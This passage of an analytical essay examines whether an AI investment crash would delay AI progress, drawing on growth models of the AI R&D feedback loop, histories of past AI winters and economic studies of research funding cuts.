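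There is little sign that compute growth rose to eightfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the same rate as before. A leading company's research compute can grow faster than the world's stock for a while, and public estimates of training compute since 2024 are poor. But the gap between 3.3-fold and eightfold is large, so faster compute growth probably explains only part of the speed-up.

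New training methods are a likely cause. Todd describes how developers succeeded in 2024 in using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems. The computing for this stage of training DeepSeek-R1, an early Chinese reasoning model, probably cost only about $1 million, so the largest companies could afford to scale it up roughly a thousandfold. Spending on reinforcement learning could therefore grow far faster than total spending until it took up a large part of the budget. After that, the horizon might go back to growing more slowly even without a downturn.

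AI systems may also have been helping to improve the methods, which is the possibility that Whitfill and colleagues assume away.

### The software feedback loop

In a software feedback loop, AI speeds up its own improvement without extra hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes such a loop, and that their forecasts apply only until one takes hold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the possibility should be taken seriously. It considers AI systems that could handle the whole cycle of AI development, from choosing a research question to testing the finished system. A company could run many copies of such an AI, so a shortage of researchers would no longer hold it back.

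Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on the "returns to R&D" (Ho and Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025). The returns are 1 if doubling the research input eventually doubles the efficiency of the methods, and 2 if it quadruples the efficiency. When returns are above 1, each round of improvement produces more than went into it. The equivalent number in the Whitfill model is $\lambda/\beta$. Its value for OpenAI is 0.95, so close to 1 that a small error could mean the true value is above 1.

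Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, try to measure how strong the loop is now. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a company had no more human researchers or training compute than before. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form, their condition is

$$r\times s\times k>1$$

where $r$ is the returns to R&D, $s$ is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more index point, and $k$ is the number of points gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. They set $r$ at 1, because methods and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, and estimate $k$ at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if $s$ is above 0.15. In other words, a system one point better has to make research 15% more productive. Methods that are 15%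 more efficient are worth about one index point, so each point pays for the next.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at 9% per point or less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

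On these numbers the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is smaller than it looks. The 9% is an average, and later points have probably helped more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last nine of the 16 points, those points were worth 15% each. The threshold also depends on how fast methods have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year but list another estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The model by Whitfill and colleagues implies 3.5-fold, but its confidence interval runs from about two to 37, too wide to rule out either estimate.

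The AI companies' own figures measure activity more than results. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and each engineer there merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But the people who review the code have become the bottleneck. As Todd illustrates, if coding is half of an engineer's work and becomes ten times faster, her total output only about doubles, because the other half takes as long as before.

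OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This measures how much OpenAI uses its systems but doesn't show what the company gets in return. The share could also still be small if it started near zero. Anthropic measured something closer to research itself by comparing Claude's choices about what to do next in a research project with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

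If the loop is strong, the length of the tasks that AI can do for a company's own staff should also grow faster than before. Naam found that it grew only slowly at OpenAI, which suggests that the company's heavy use of AI had not yet had this effect. The best evidence for the loop is the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic in November and did not attribute to extra computing power. If METR is right, the second equation of the Whitfill model leaves out an effect that already matters a great deal, at least at one company.

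In an equation like Jones's, however, a one-time boost to research productivity speeds up progress only for a while, because ideas get harder to find and growth settles back to its old rate. AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the higher pace. METR's study of AI agents that try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, suggests that this could be difficult. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical analysis, also finds that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, and that much depends on how long each cycle of the loop takes.

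### Why the loop still needs money

A company in a funding downturn could not rely on the loop to make up for missing chips, because AI systems that do research need chips, both to run and to experiment. OpenAI's 100-fold figure means that AI coding is taking a growing share of its research compute.

Many better methods may also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that methods for the first stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. They illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case, in which

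$$\text{capability}=\min(A,C)\times C$$

While $A$ is smaller than $C$, better methods raise capability. Once $A$ reaches $C$, capability stays at $C^2$ until the company can afford a larger training run, however much the methods improve. In this model, even a brilliant automated researcher with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful things to discover.

Cunningham and colleagues also give the counterargument that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers might recover part of the lost progress by looking for methods that get more out of small runs, as universities already do.

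The loop in which revenue pays for more chips depends directly on money. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a professional, which could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. An industry that earned this much would not need outside investors. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies currently pay for most of their spending with outside investment, so their budgets depend on what investors expect. If those expectations fell, the loop could break even while the models were still improving.

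### How long a delay might last

Few people have estimated how long a crash would delay progress. In the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a commenter estimated that a burst bubble might leave AI developers with as little as a third of the compute they would otherwise have by 2031. The optimistic projection was a 200- to 400-fold increase over current models. A threefold shortfall is 1.6 doublings, or about 11 months of growth at the pre-crash rate. If a crash is a single setback of this size, after which growth resumes, the expected delay is short.

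Todd (2024) wrote in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* that a 50% fall in the shares of AI companies might lengthen his timeline by a couple of years. He considered how much investment such a fall would prevent and how much it would reveal about demand for AI.

A reader of the post replied that AI is unusually sensitive to investment because progress depends on exponential growth in both compute and the number of researchers. The reader contrasted this with Apple, which held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But he said past spending had already locked in much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and new advances might have brought investors back by then. This persuaded the reader that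 falling investment and slower progress were less likely to reinforce each other. Todd's argument works best for a short downturn. He also conceded that companies had begun to borrow more of the money for their chips since he wrote the post, which makes investment less likely to hold up after a crash.

*Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay from around the time OpenAI released its o3 model, predicts that a bear market would force AI companies to earn profits, so they would move money and staff from AGI research to products such as customer-service agents. This would slow research even if no company failed. A commenter replied that AGI research might then survive inside profitable technology firms or with government money. Google and xAI could fund their own research, Microsoft and Amazon could support OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither the United States nor China would want to lose the race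 for lack of private funds.

This reply is a good argument that a crash would not end the pursuit of AGI, but a weaker one that it would make little difference to the date. Under the Whitfill model, even a rich company committed enough to hold its research spending constant through a downturn would see its models' time horizon double only every 16 to 32 months. To avoid a delay, it would have to keep multiplying its spending. Todd wrote in 2025 that Google, Microsoft and Meta earned $50 billion to $100 billion a year in profit, enough for a $10 billion training run but not for the hundreds of billions that another tenfold increase would take. He thought the step after that would cost trillions, and would happen only if AI became a top military priority or was already earning trillions. The commenter also suggested that o3-level systems were only a few steps from superintelligence and that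 brute scaling was the dumbest way to get there. Someone who believes this has reason to expect a short delay, because the remaining steps would not need much more compute.

In *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd expects compute and the research workforce to keep growing quickly until somewhere between 2028 and 2032, when money, electricity, chip production and the number of researchers will all become harder to expand. He thinks AGI is most likely to arrive while these inputs are growing fastest. If it has not arrived by then, its chance of arriving in any given year drops, and the remaining probability spreads over the following decades. Todd considers transformative AI by about 2030 and a marked slowdown roughly equally likely.

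His illustration somewhat overstates the slowdown. He writes that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of threefold, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. That estimate fits 50% annual growth in the two combined. If each grows by 50%, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year, and the leap takes about seven years.

To see what Todd's view implies for a downturn, suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year of rapid growth and a 2% chance in each year after growth slows. If rapid growth never ended, the chance that AGI had arrived would reach 50% in under seven years. Reaching 50% would take 13 years if growth slowed after five years, and 26 if a crash ended rapid growth after only two. The same crash would change the forecast much less for someone who thinks AGI requires a new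 idea that extra chips would not bring any closer, because that person never thought the yearly chance was high.

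## What earlier AI funding downturns did to research

AI researchers have lost funding several times since the 1960s. Popular histories describe two AI winters, when funding and interest fell sharply. A 2014 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* article dates them to 1974–80 and 1987–93. The evidence for the first winter is weak, but the second did happen, and by some measures it lasted about twenty years. Research continued through both periods, but its direction changed.

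### Machine translation after 1966

Machine translation was one of the first kinds of AI research that American military agencies funded, and the first to lose its funding. By 1964 its sponsors were worried about slow progress, so the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA backed a scientific panel to investigate. J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories led the panel, called the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC (1966) concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation and recommended computer aids for human translators instead.

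Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and that an interest in the field was almost shameful for a long time afterwards. In *Machine Translation*, a general history, Hutchins says most funding stopped for only a decade. Both figures could be right if small projects returned well before large budgets did.

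*These can be aptly compared with the challenges* (2008), a post on the blog Earning My Turns, quotes a researcher who went back to the committee's report and found that it also had a positive message about computational linguistics, the science behind machine translation. The committee's comparison with human translators was a little unfair. The US Air Force and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, were already using machine translation systems, and many of their readers accepted the poor output because it came quickly.

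ALPAC's report hurt one subfield but did not start an AI winter. Other AI laboratories were getting more money at the time, and historians usually call the mid-1960s a golden age.

### American laboratories in the 1970s

Most of the other money came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In the 1960s it supported a few favoured AI groups, mainly at MIT and Stanford, without competitive review and without asking for specific results. The sums were small. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, MIT's Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI.

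In the usual account, the Mansfield Amendment ended this generosity. Congress passed it in November 1969, during the Vietnam War, out of concern about the military's influence on universities. It allowed the Defense Department to support only basic research with a "direct and apparent" military use. In the same year, Lawrence Roberts took charge of ARPA's computing office and gave AI its own budget line, which exposed the field to more scrutiny from the Pentagon and Congress.

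The National Research Council agrees that researchers felt constrained and, to some extent, were. But it reports that DARPA's funding for AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". DARPA mainly asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. The Council relied on published accounts and interviews and made little use of agency records, so its account lacks year-by-year funding figures. Still, it interviewed several leaders of AI research centres, who would probably have remembered a large cut.

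The Mansfield Amendment did not stop DARPA from starting large AI projects. In 1971, two years after the amendment, Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to a speech programme that aimed to build a system that could understand continuous speech. This was more than Project MAC's whole annual budget. Roberts went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, whose chairman was again Pierce.

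After five years, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came close to the programme's goals and may have exceeded them, but DARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed beforehand on how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure, and DARPA dropped a planned five-year extension. It did not fund speech recognition research on a large scale again until 1984.

The gap of about eight years probably did not delay the technology by eight years. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on a statistical approach to speech at Carnegie Mellon, continued that work at IBM from 1975. Their program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and in 1997 the company launched a product that could transcribe continuous speech on a personal computer. The Bakers had started building it after they realised, late in 1993, that desktop computers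 would soon be fast enough. Slow computers seem to have held them back more than the loss of DARPA's money did.

Robotics did worse. In the mid-1970s DARPA moved funds from robotics to research with a definite military purpose. This hurt SRI, a Californian institute that had built Shakey, a robot that could plan its own actions. Peter Hart, a leading researcher there, switched to expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and became known for one used in geology. He later ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger and co-founded a start-up. His case suggests that a cut to one line of research can lead people to change topics without leaving the field.

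In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. He cites the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew by about 23% a year during what people usually consider the worst part of the winter, slightly faster than before. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. References to artificial intelligence in Google's database of English-language texts also increased through the 1970s.

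Joining a society is cheap, so these figures are better evidence of interest than of funding. SIGART's growth may also owe as much to the rise of computer science as to enthusiasm for AI. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, growth of about 20% a year. But interest has to fall for there to be a winter, and Haigh's figures are strong evidence that it didn't.

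Haigh also argues, plausibly, that people remember a winter because DARPA's stricter rules mostly affected a few elite laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote talks and wrote the memoirs. At the main international AI conference of 1977, three of the field's founders and their academic descendants gave six of the nine invited papers.

### Britain after the Lighthill report

The usual story of the downturn in Britain centres on a damning report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Brian Flowers commissioned it as head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the report was meant to help the council decide on requests for AI funding. In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill (1972) offered the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading the literature. He worked on it for 39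 days and charged £491.40, according to archival records cited in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020).

Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- **Category A** was advanced automation, such as industrial control.
- **Category B** was the building of robots, which he described as a bridge between the other two.
- **Category C** was the use of computers to study the brain.

He saw value in A and C but little in B, and he thought the successes that people credited to AI came from the established disciplines on either side. He also found some work in A disappointing, especially programs that prove mathematical theorems. The number of possible steps in a proof grows so quickly that a faster computer hardly helps, a problem known as combinatorial explosion.

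One AI program did impress Lighthill: Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which could hold a conversation about coloured blocks on a simulated table. But he wrote that "one swallow does not make a summer". He was right to be cautious, since Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the conversation and that the program was never reliable, even with blocks.

The council published the report in 1973 with four replies (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973). Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought AI was scientifically valuable mainly because it made theories of human thought precise enough to test, and he wanted more attention to the mind's software than to its hardware. Donald Michie, who led Britain's most important AI laboratory, at Edinburgh, disputed Lighthill's reading of the field and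 was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and hasty. The American researcher John McCarthy objected to the report's three categories, which he thought would make no sense to most people in AI. The categories were not entirely Lighthill's invention. Agar points out that Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field for the same council in the 1960s, with the bridge as a channel of communication.

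Agar finds that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although it presented his report as independent. The Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) accepts this finding and calls the steer "quite a strong" one. Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If he is right, the report resulted partly from a funding decision, and it is poor evidence that an independent review of the science ended the funding.

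Agar also thinks Lighthill was applying his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. This makes his hostility to Michie slightly odd, because Michie linked his projects to industrial uses and helped launch a company that sold his department's software. Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew this.

The consequences of Lighthill's report are harder to establish. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after it had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to a less central role. Needham and a colleague, reviewing British AI in the same year, recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that its resources had been limited. Haigh considers it unclear whether the report set off an international collapse. After the report, the US Defense Department set up a panel to assess DARPA's AI programme,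 and the National Research Council thinks that Lighthill's review and the panel's both contributed to the cuts in robotics. But Saul Amarel, a leading American researcher, maintained that Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country".

### The expert-systems boom and its collapse

Government funding for AI grew quickly in the early 1980s and private investors joined in, both attracted by expert systems. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the most famous one, XCON, which turned customers' orders into manufacturing plans for the computer maker DEC. The first version contained 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

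Fear of Japanese competition also helped. The Japanese government's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that were easier to use, partly by letting people communicate with them in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who pioneered expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake American computing unless the United States invested heavily in these systems. He was not a neutral adviser, since he co-founded three companies in the field. Britain responded to the same competition with its Alvey programme, and Europe with ESPRIT.

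In 1983, DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. It promised three military applications: an assistant for pilots, a self-driving vehicle, and a system for managing air battles at sea. DARPA told Congress that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. About 60% of the money went to industry.

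The National Research Council published federal AI budgets for 1984 to 1988, shown below in millions of dollars. The Strategic Computing row is the difference between the Council's two totals.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| Other applied research | 12.5 | 31 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 73 |
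| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

Public funding for AI more than doubled between 1984 and 1986, then rose by only 9% over the next two years, hardly more than inflation. It was still rising in 1988, a year after the AI winter supposedly began. The winter started with this near halt in growth, at about the time that attendance at AI conferences peaked, in 1986.

The private market crashed first. Expert-system companies often ran their software on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language AI researchers preferred. General-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy a Lisp machine, and the companies that made them collapsed. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the whole crash in expert systems to this dependence on special hardware.

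Hardware cannot be the full explanation, because developers also sold expert-system software for cheaper machines. Haigh stresses the cost of upkeep. Companies that had bought software to replace experts found they needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, particularly because a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

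Strategic Computing faded more slowly. Its contractors struggled to meet their milestones, and at the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on the self-driving vehicle. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom Haigh quotes, write that DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and moved the money toward high-performance numerical computing. General budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed. By the end of 1988 the programme had spent about $435 million of the planned $1 billion.

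Later figures are less complete. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million a year to $22 million between 1991 and 1996, a drop of 37%. That budget also covered work outside AI, and DARPA funded AI under other headings too, such as the Intelligent Systems and Software programme, which received about $60 million in 1995. The drop is therefore better evidence of a cut to basic research than of the total loss of AI funding.

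Start-ups could no longer raise money, and corporate AI groups lost status or changed their names. Universities reacted more slowly. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh finds no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left for other subjects in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Combined attendance at AI conferences kept falling until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By 2010, references to AI in Google's database were less than a third as common as at their peak.

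Haigh therefore describes the winter as a two-decade slump, far longer than the six years in the usual account. His measures may make it look somewhat worse than it was, because people avoided the label "AI". In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale had warned of a winter in which everyone would hurriedly rename their research projects. Businesses kept using encoded rules in the 1990s but called them "business logic". According to the National Research Council, expert systems still had a North American market of about $250 million a year, and annual AI-related patents in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Changes in patent rules explain some of the increase, but the technology was still spreading.

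The slump was not worldwide either. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. If the same happened in other countries, accounts based on the United States and Britain overstate how much research the world lost.

### How the methods changed

AI researchers changed their main approach twice between the 1960s and the 1990s. Most of the new methods were older than the funding cuts, which is a reason to doubt that the cuts caused the changes.

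Research first shifted from general reasoning to knowledge. Early programs such as the General Problem Solver used rules of thumb meant for many kinds of problem. By the 1970s, most researchers had concluded that a program also needed extensive knowledge of its subject. DARPA's demand for practical results favoured this work, since expert systems were easier to justify to the military than programs that played checkers. But DENDRAL, the first well-known expert system, dates from 1965, four years before the Mansfield Amendment. It worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and part of its early funding came from NASA, which hoped to use it on other planets.

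Researchers also had technical reasons to change. In the 1970s, mathematicians developed ways to measure how hard a problem is for any computer, and many of AI's central problems turned out to be NP-complete or worse. Nobody knows a method for solving such problems that stays fast as they get bigger. This would have limited general-purpose reasoners however much funding DARPA provided.

The second change was from handwritten rules to statistics. It began in speech recognition, where the Bakers at Carnegie Mellon and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM used hidden Markov models. In simple terms, these models learn from examples how likely one word is to follow another, and use those probabilities to guess what a speaker said. Jelinek's group trained them mostly on 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. By 1984 the group could reliably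 transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence.

IBM paid for this research because it hoped speech recognition would help sell mainframes, and it did not think of the work as AI. In the late 1980s the group extended its methods to translation and did very well there too. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in most language research. The approach that eventually worked needed more text and computing power than researchers had in 1966, when ALPAC published its report, so another twenty years of funding for the old approach might have produced little.

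Judea Pearl of the University of California brought probability into the rest of AI. In the mid-1980s, when expert systems were attracting most of the money, he developed Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. He published his book on them in 1988. Haigh argues that the winter made the field more open to such ideas because researchers had lost faith in the previously dominant approaches. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard 1995 textbook gave probabilistic methods a central place.

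Neural networks, the basis of today's AI systems, were neglected for longer. In the late 1950s the US military funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise images. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a book that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognise only a limited range of patterns. By the 1980s the major AI textbooks left neural networks out or dismissed them in a sentence or two. They fell out of favour in a decade when, on Haigh's evidence, the AI community was growing quickly, so an idea can evidently lose support because of intellectual fashion even when there is no general shortage of money.

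Neural-network research survived in places that did not depend on AI budgets. Some researchers worked in psychology or electrical engineering departments, and others called their field pattern recognition. In 1986, the peak year of the expert-systems boom, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on back-propagation, a way to train networks with several layers. Hinton soon left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. Money for AI was still plentiful in the United States when he left.

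Bell Laboratories did some of the most successful early work on neural networks. From the mid-1980s its researchers trained them to read handwritten digits, using data from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate the reading of ZIP codes. In 1996 the technology went into machines that read cheques. But neural networks remained marginal until 2012, when Hinton and two students easily won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, which ran on graphics processors. Small groups could still compete with large ones. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students matched, in a few months, a speech system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade.

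Larger grants would probably have helped neural-network researchers in the 1990s, but it is hard to say how much. Their methods needed a lot of data and computing power, and more money could have bought only some of both. Graphics processors later gave them cheap parallel computing without their having to pay to develop the chips.

### How far the analogy holds

Fewer past downturns are useful for comparison than a list of them suggests. ALPAC's report affected one subfield, and the Lighthill report mainly affected one laboratory. In the 1970s, American researchers faced stricter funding terms more than large cuts. Funding and interest both fell across most of AI only in the late 1980s, and one case is too few to calculate an average delay to add to today's timelines.

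In most of the episodes, bad results came before the cuts. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, the last of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, identifies disappointment as the main theme of AI's history before the current boom, because methods that impressed on toy problems failed to scale up. Progress might therefore have slowed even without the cuts. The Mansfield Amendment is the best exception, since Congress passed it for reasons unrelated to AI's performance. However, funding at the main laboratories hardly fell, so the episode mostly shows what happens when a sponsor attaches conditions rather than when it cuts funding.

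Computing is the biggest difference between then and now. Early researchers needed expensive machines, which Haigh counts among the reasons AI depended on so few sponsors. But AI was a small part of the computer market, and manufacturers kept improving their products for other customers, so a researcher with a shrinking grant could often buy more computing every year. In the first section's notation, a funding cut reduced the number of people trying to improve $A$, the efficiency of the methods, while $C$, the compute available to each of them, could keep rising.

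AI recovered from earlier winters partly on hardware that other industries had paid for. AI developers now spend most of their money on compute, so a funding cut would directly slow the growth of their research compute, $C$. The earlier winters are therefore not a test of the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which progress depends on how fast a company's research compute grows. Falling chip prices would still help after a crash, but probably less than they did in the 1990s, because leading models now need far more computing than falling prices alone could provide.

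The sums involved are also much larger now. A single $10 billion training run, which Sarma and colleagues propose as a test of current methods, would cost ten times what DARPA planned to spend on all of Strategic Computing, before adjusting for inflation. Public agencies in the 1970s could replace a lost grant fairly easily if they wanted to, but replacing the budget of a leading AI company would be a major political decision.

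The private side of the 1980s AI boom is the closest parallel to today's industry. Start-ups and makers of special hardware failed within a few years, while professors kept their posts. Much of the leading research now takes place inside companies, so a sudden loss of investment could affect a larger share of it than it did then. But some of today's developers belong to very profitable firms, while a company that sold only Lisp machines had no other income.

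A market crash might also reduce funding for researchers outside companies. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares the expert-systems boom with today's language-model boom and observes that commercial busts have affected research funding as well as investment. This fits what happened after 1987, when AI went out of fashion and universities found grants harder to win. A forecaster who assumes that public money would fill the gap after a crash needs a reason to think this time would be different, such as rivalry with another country. Rivalry with the Soviet Union helped bring public money into early AI research, and fear of Japanese economic competition did the same in the 1980s.

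Past downturns are a better guide to how a funding cut would change the direction of AI research than to how it would change the pace. Sponsors who kept funding research usually asked for practical results sooner, and DARPA's later speech programmes illustrate a possible drawback. DARPA tested every group on the same tasks each year, which spread successful techniques quickly but may have narrowed the range of approaches tried. Researchers outside those programmes had more freedom, though less money.

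The history of neural networks doesn't show that winters are good for research, because people remember the neglected idea that succeeded. Artificial life, which simulated evolving organisms in software, also attracted interest in the early 1990s, when AI was open to new approaches, but it achieved little as a unified field. Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge as rules, began in the boom of the 1980s and survived the winter in a private company. It has about 30 million rules but is nowhere close to general intelligence. Ideas abandoned early for lack of money left far fewer records, and nobody knows how many would have worked.

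## Statistical studies of what funding shocks do to research

In most of AI's earlier downturns, funding cuts followed disappointing results, so we cannot tell from them how much of the slowdown the cuts caused. Economists have studied funding shocks in other fields that were not caused by the research itself. They find that university researchers who lose public grants do less basic research, and that investors with less money choose safer start-ups. Large companies may become slightly more exploratory in a slump, though that evidence concerns weak demand rather than lost funding.

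### Separating a cut from its cause

Let a field's research output, $y$, depend on its funding, $F$, and on how promising its ideas are, $Q$:

$$y=aF+bQ$$

The aim is to find $a$, the effect of money alone. Nobody can measure $Q$ well. A statistician who ignores it and simply compares output with funding will, on average, get

$$\hat a=a+b\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

Sponsors prefer promising fields, so $F$ and $Q$ tend to rise and fall together. The last term is then positive, and the estimate exaggerates the effect of funding. It includes a decline that would have happened even without the loss of grants, because the field had run out of ideas.

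The remedy is to use only funding changes unrelated to $Q$, for which the last term is zero. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from venture capital, the business of investing in young private companies. Richard Townsend found that after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, investors with heavy holdings in information technology were more likely to stop funding their companies in other fields, such as biotechnology. The crash did not make those companies' drugs less promising, so the lost funding probably caused some companies to fail that were worth continuing.

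### Cuts in federal research grants

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for computer-science research at universities by 43%, from $214 million to $123 million. One reason it gave was that companies were paying for more university research. Babina, He and colleagues (2023) start from this decision in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* and ask how large federal cuts affect the researchers who relied on the money.

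Babina and colleagues have records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, including everyone paid from the grants, and link these people to patents, publications and tax records. Each federal programme covers a narrow field, such as research on cardiovascular disease. They identify 61 programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered, with no large change in the two years before. These drops often come from unexpected budget shortfalls at an agency. If funding had fallen because a field had run out of ideas, it would have been less likely to recover.

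The comparison is between about 1,300 researchers who got more than half their funding from one of these programmes and 16,700 whose programmes never had such a cut:

$$\text{effect}=\big(\bar y_{\text{after}}-\bar y_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{cut}}-\big(\bar y_{\text{after}}-\bar y_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{no cut}}$$

This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the cuts. Babina and colleagues found no sign that the groups were diverging beforehand. They also checked inventors and start-ups outside universities in the corresponding technologies, where federal money matters little, and saw no immediate effect. If the technologies had become less promising, those inventors and start-ups should have suffered too.

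| Outcome for an affected researcher | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Federal funding | −28% |
| Total funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that get any | +29% |
| All publications | −15% |
| Publications on basic research | −26% |
| Publications that patents later cite | +29% |
| Yearly chance of being an inventor on a patent | roughly doubled |
| Yearly chance of founding a high-tech start-up | −80% |

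The effects outlasted the cuts. Programme budgets recovered in less than three years, but the affected researchers' own federal funding stayed low. Patenting rose from the second year and was still higher after five, when the comparison ends. The effects lasted partly because affected people became about 30% less likely to work at a university. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers accounted for most of the fall in start-ups. All the effects came from researchers who had not recently won a grant and so needed new money soon.

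The cuts increased the number of patents but moved work from open science toward results that companies own. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or build a company on them, while corporate sponsors write contracts that give themselves broad rights. Of the patents that went to private firms, over 40% went to a firm that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance. The extra patents were also narrower and less cited than usual, so judging the cuts by patent counts alone would wrongly suggest that they had helped.

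Some of these estimates are less certain than others. Only about 0.23% of the researchers start a high-tech company in a given year, so the 1,300 affected people would normally start about three a year in total. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in start-ups begins at about 13%, and the interval for publications runs from about 4% to 27%. The publication data come from PubMed, a biomedical database, so they provide little evidence about computer science. Babina and colleagues also cite two studies in the health sciences that found that funding had relatively little effect on the direction of research.

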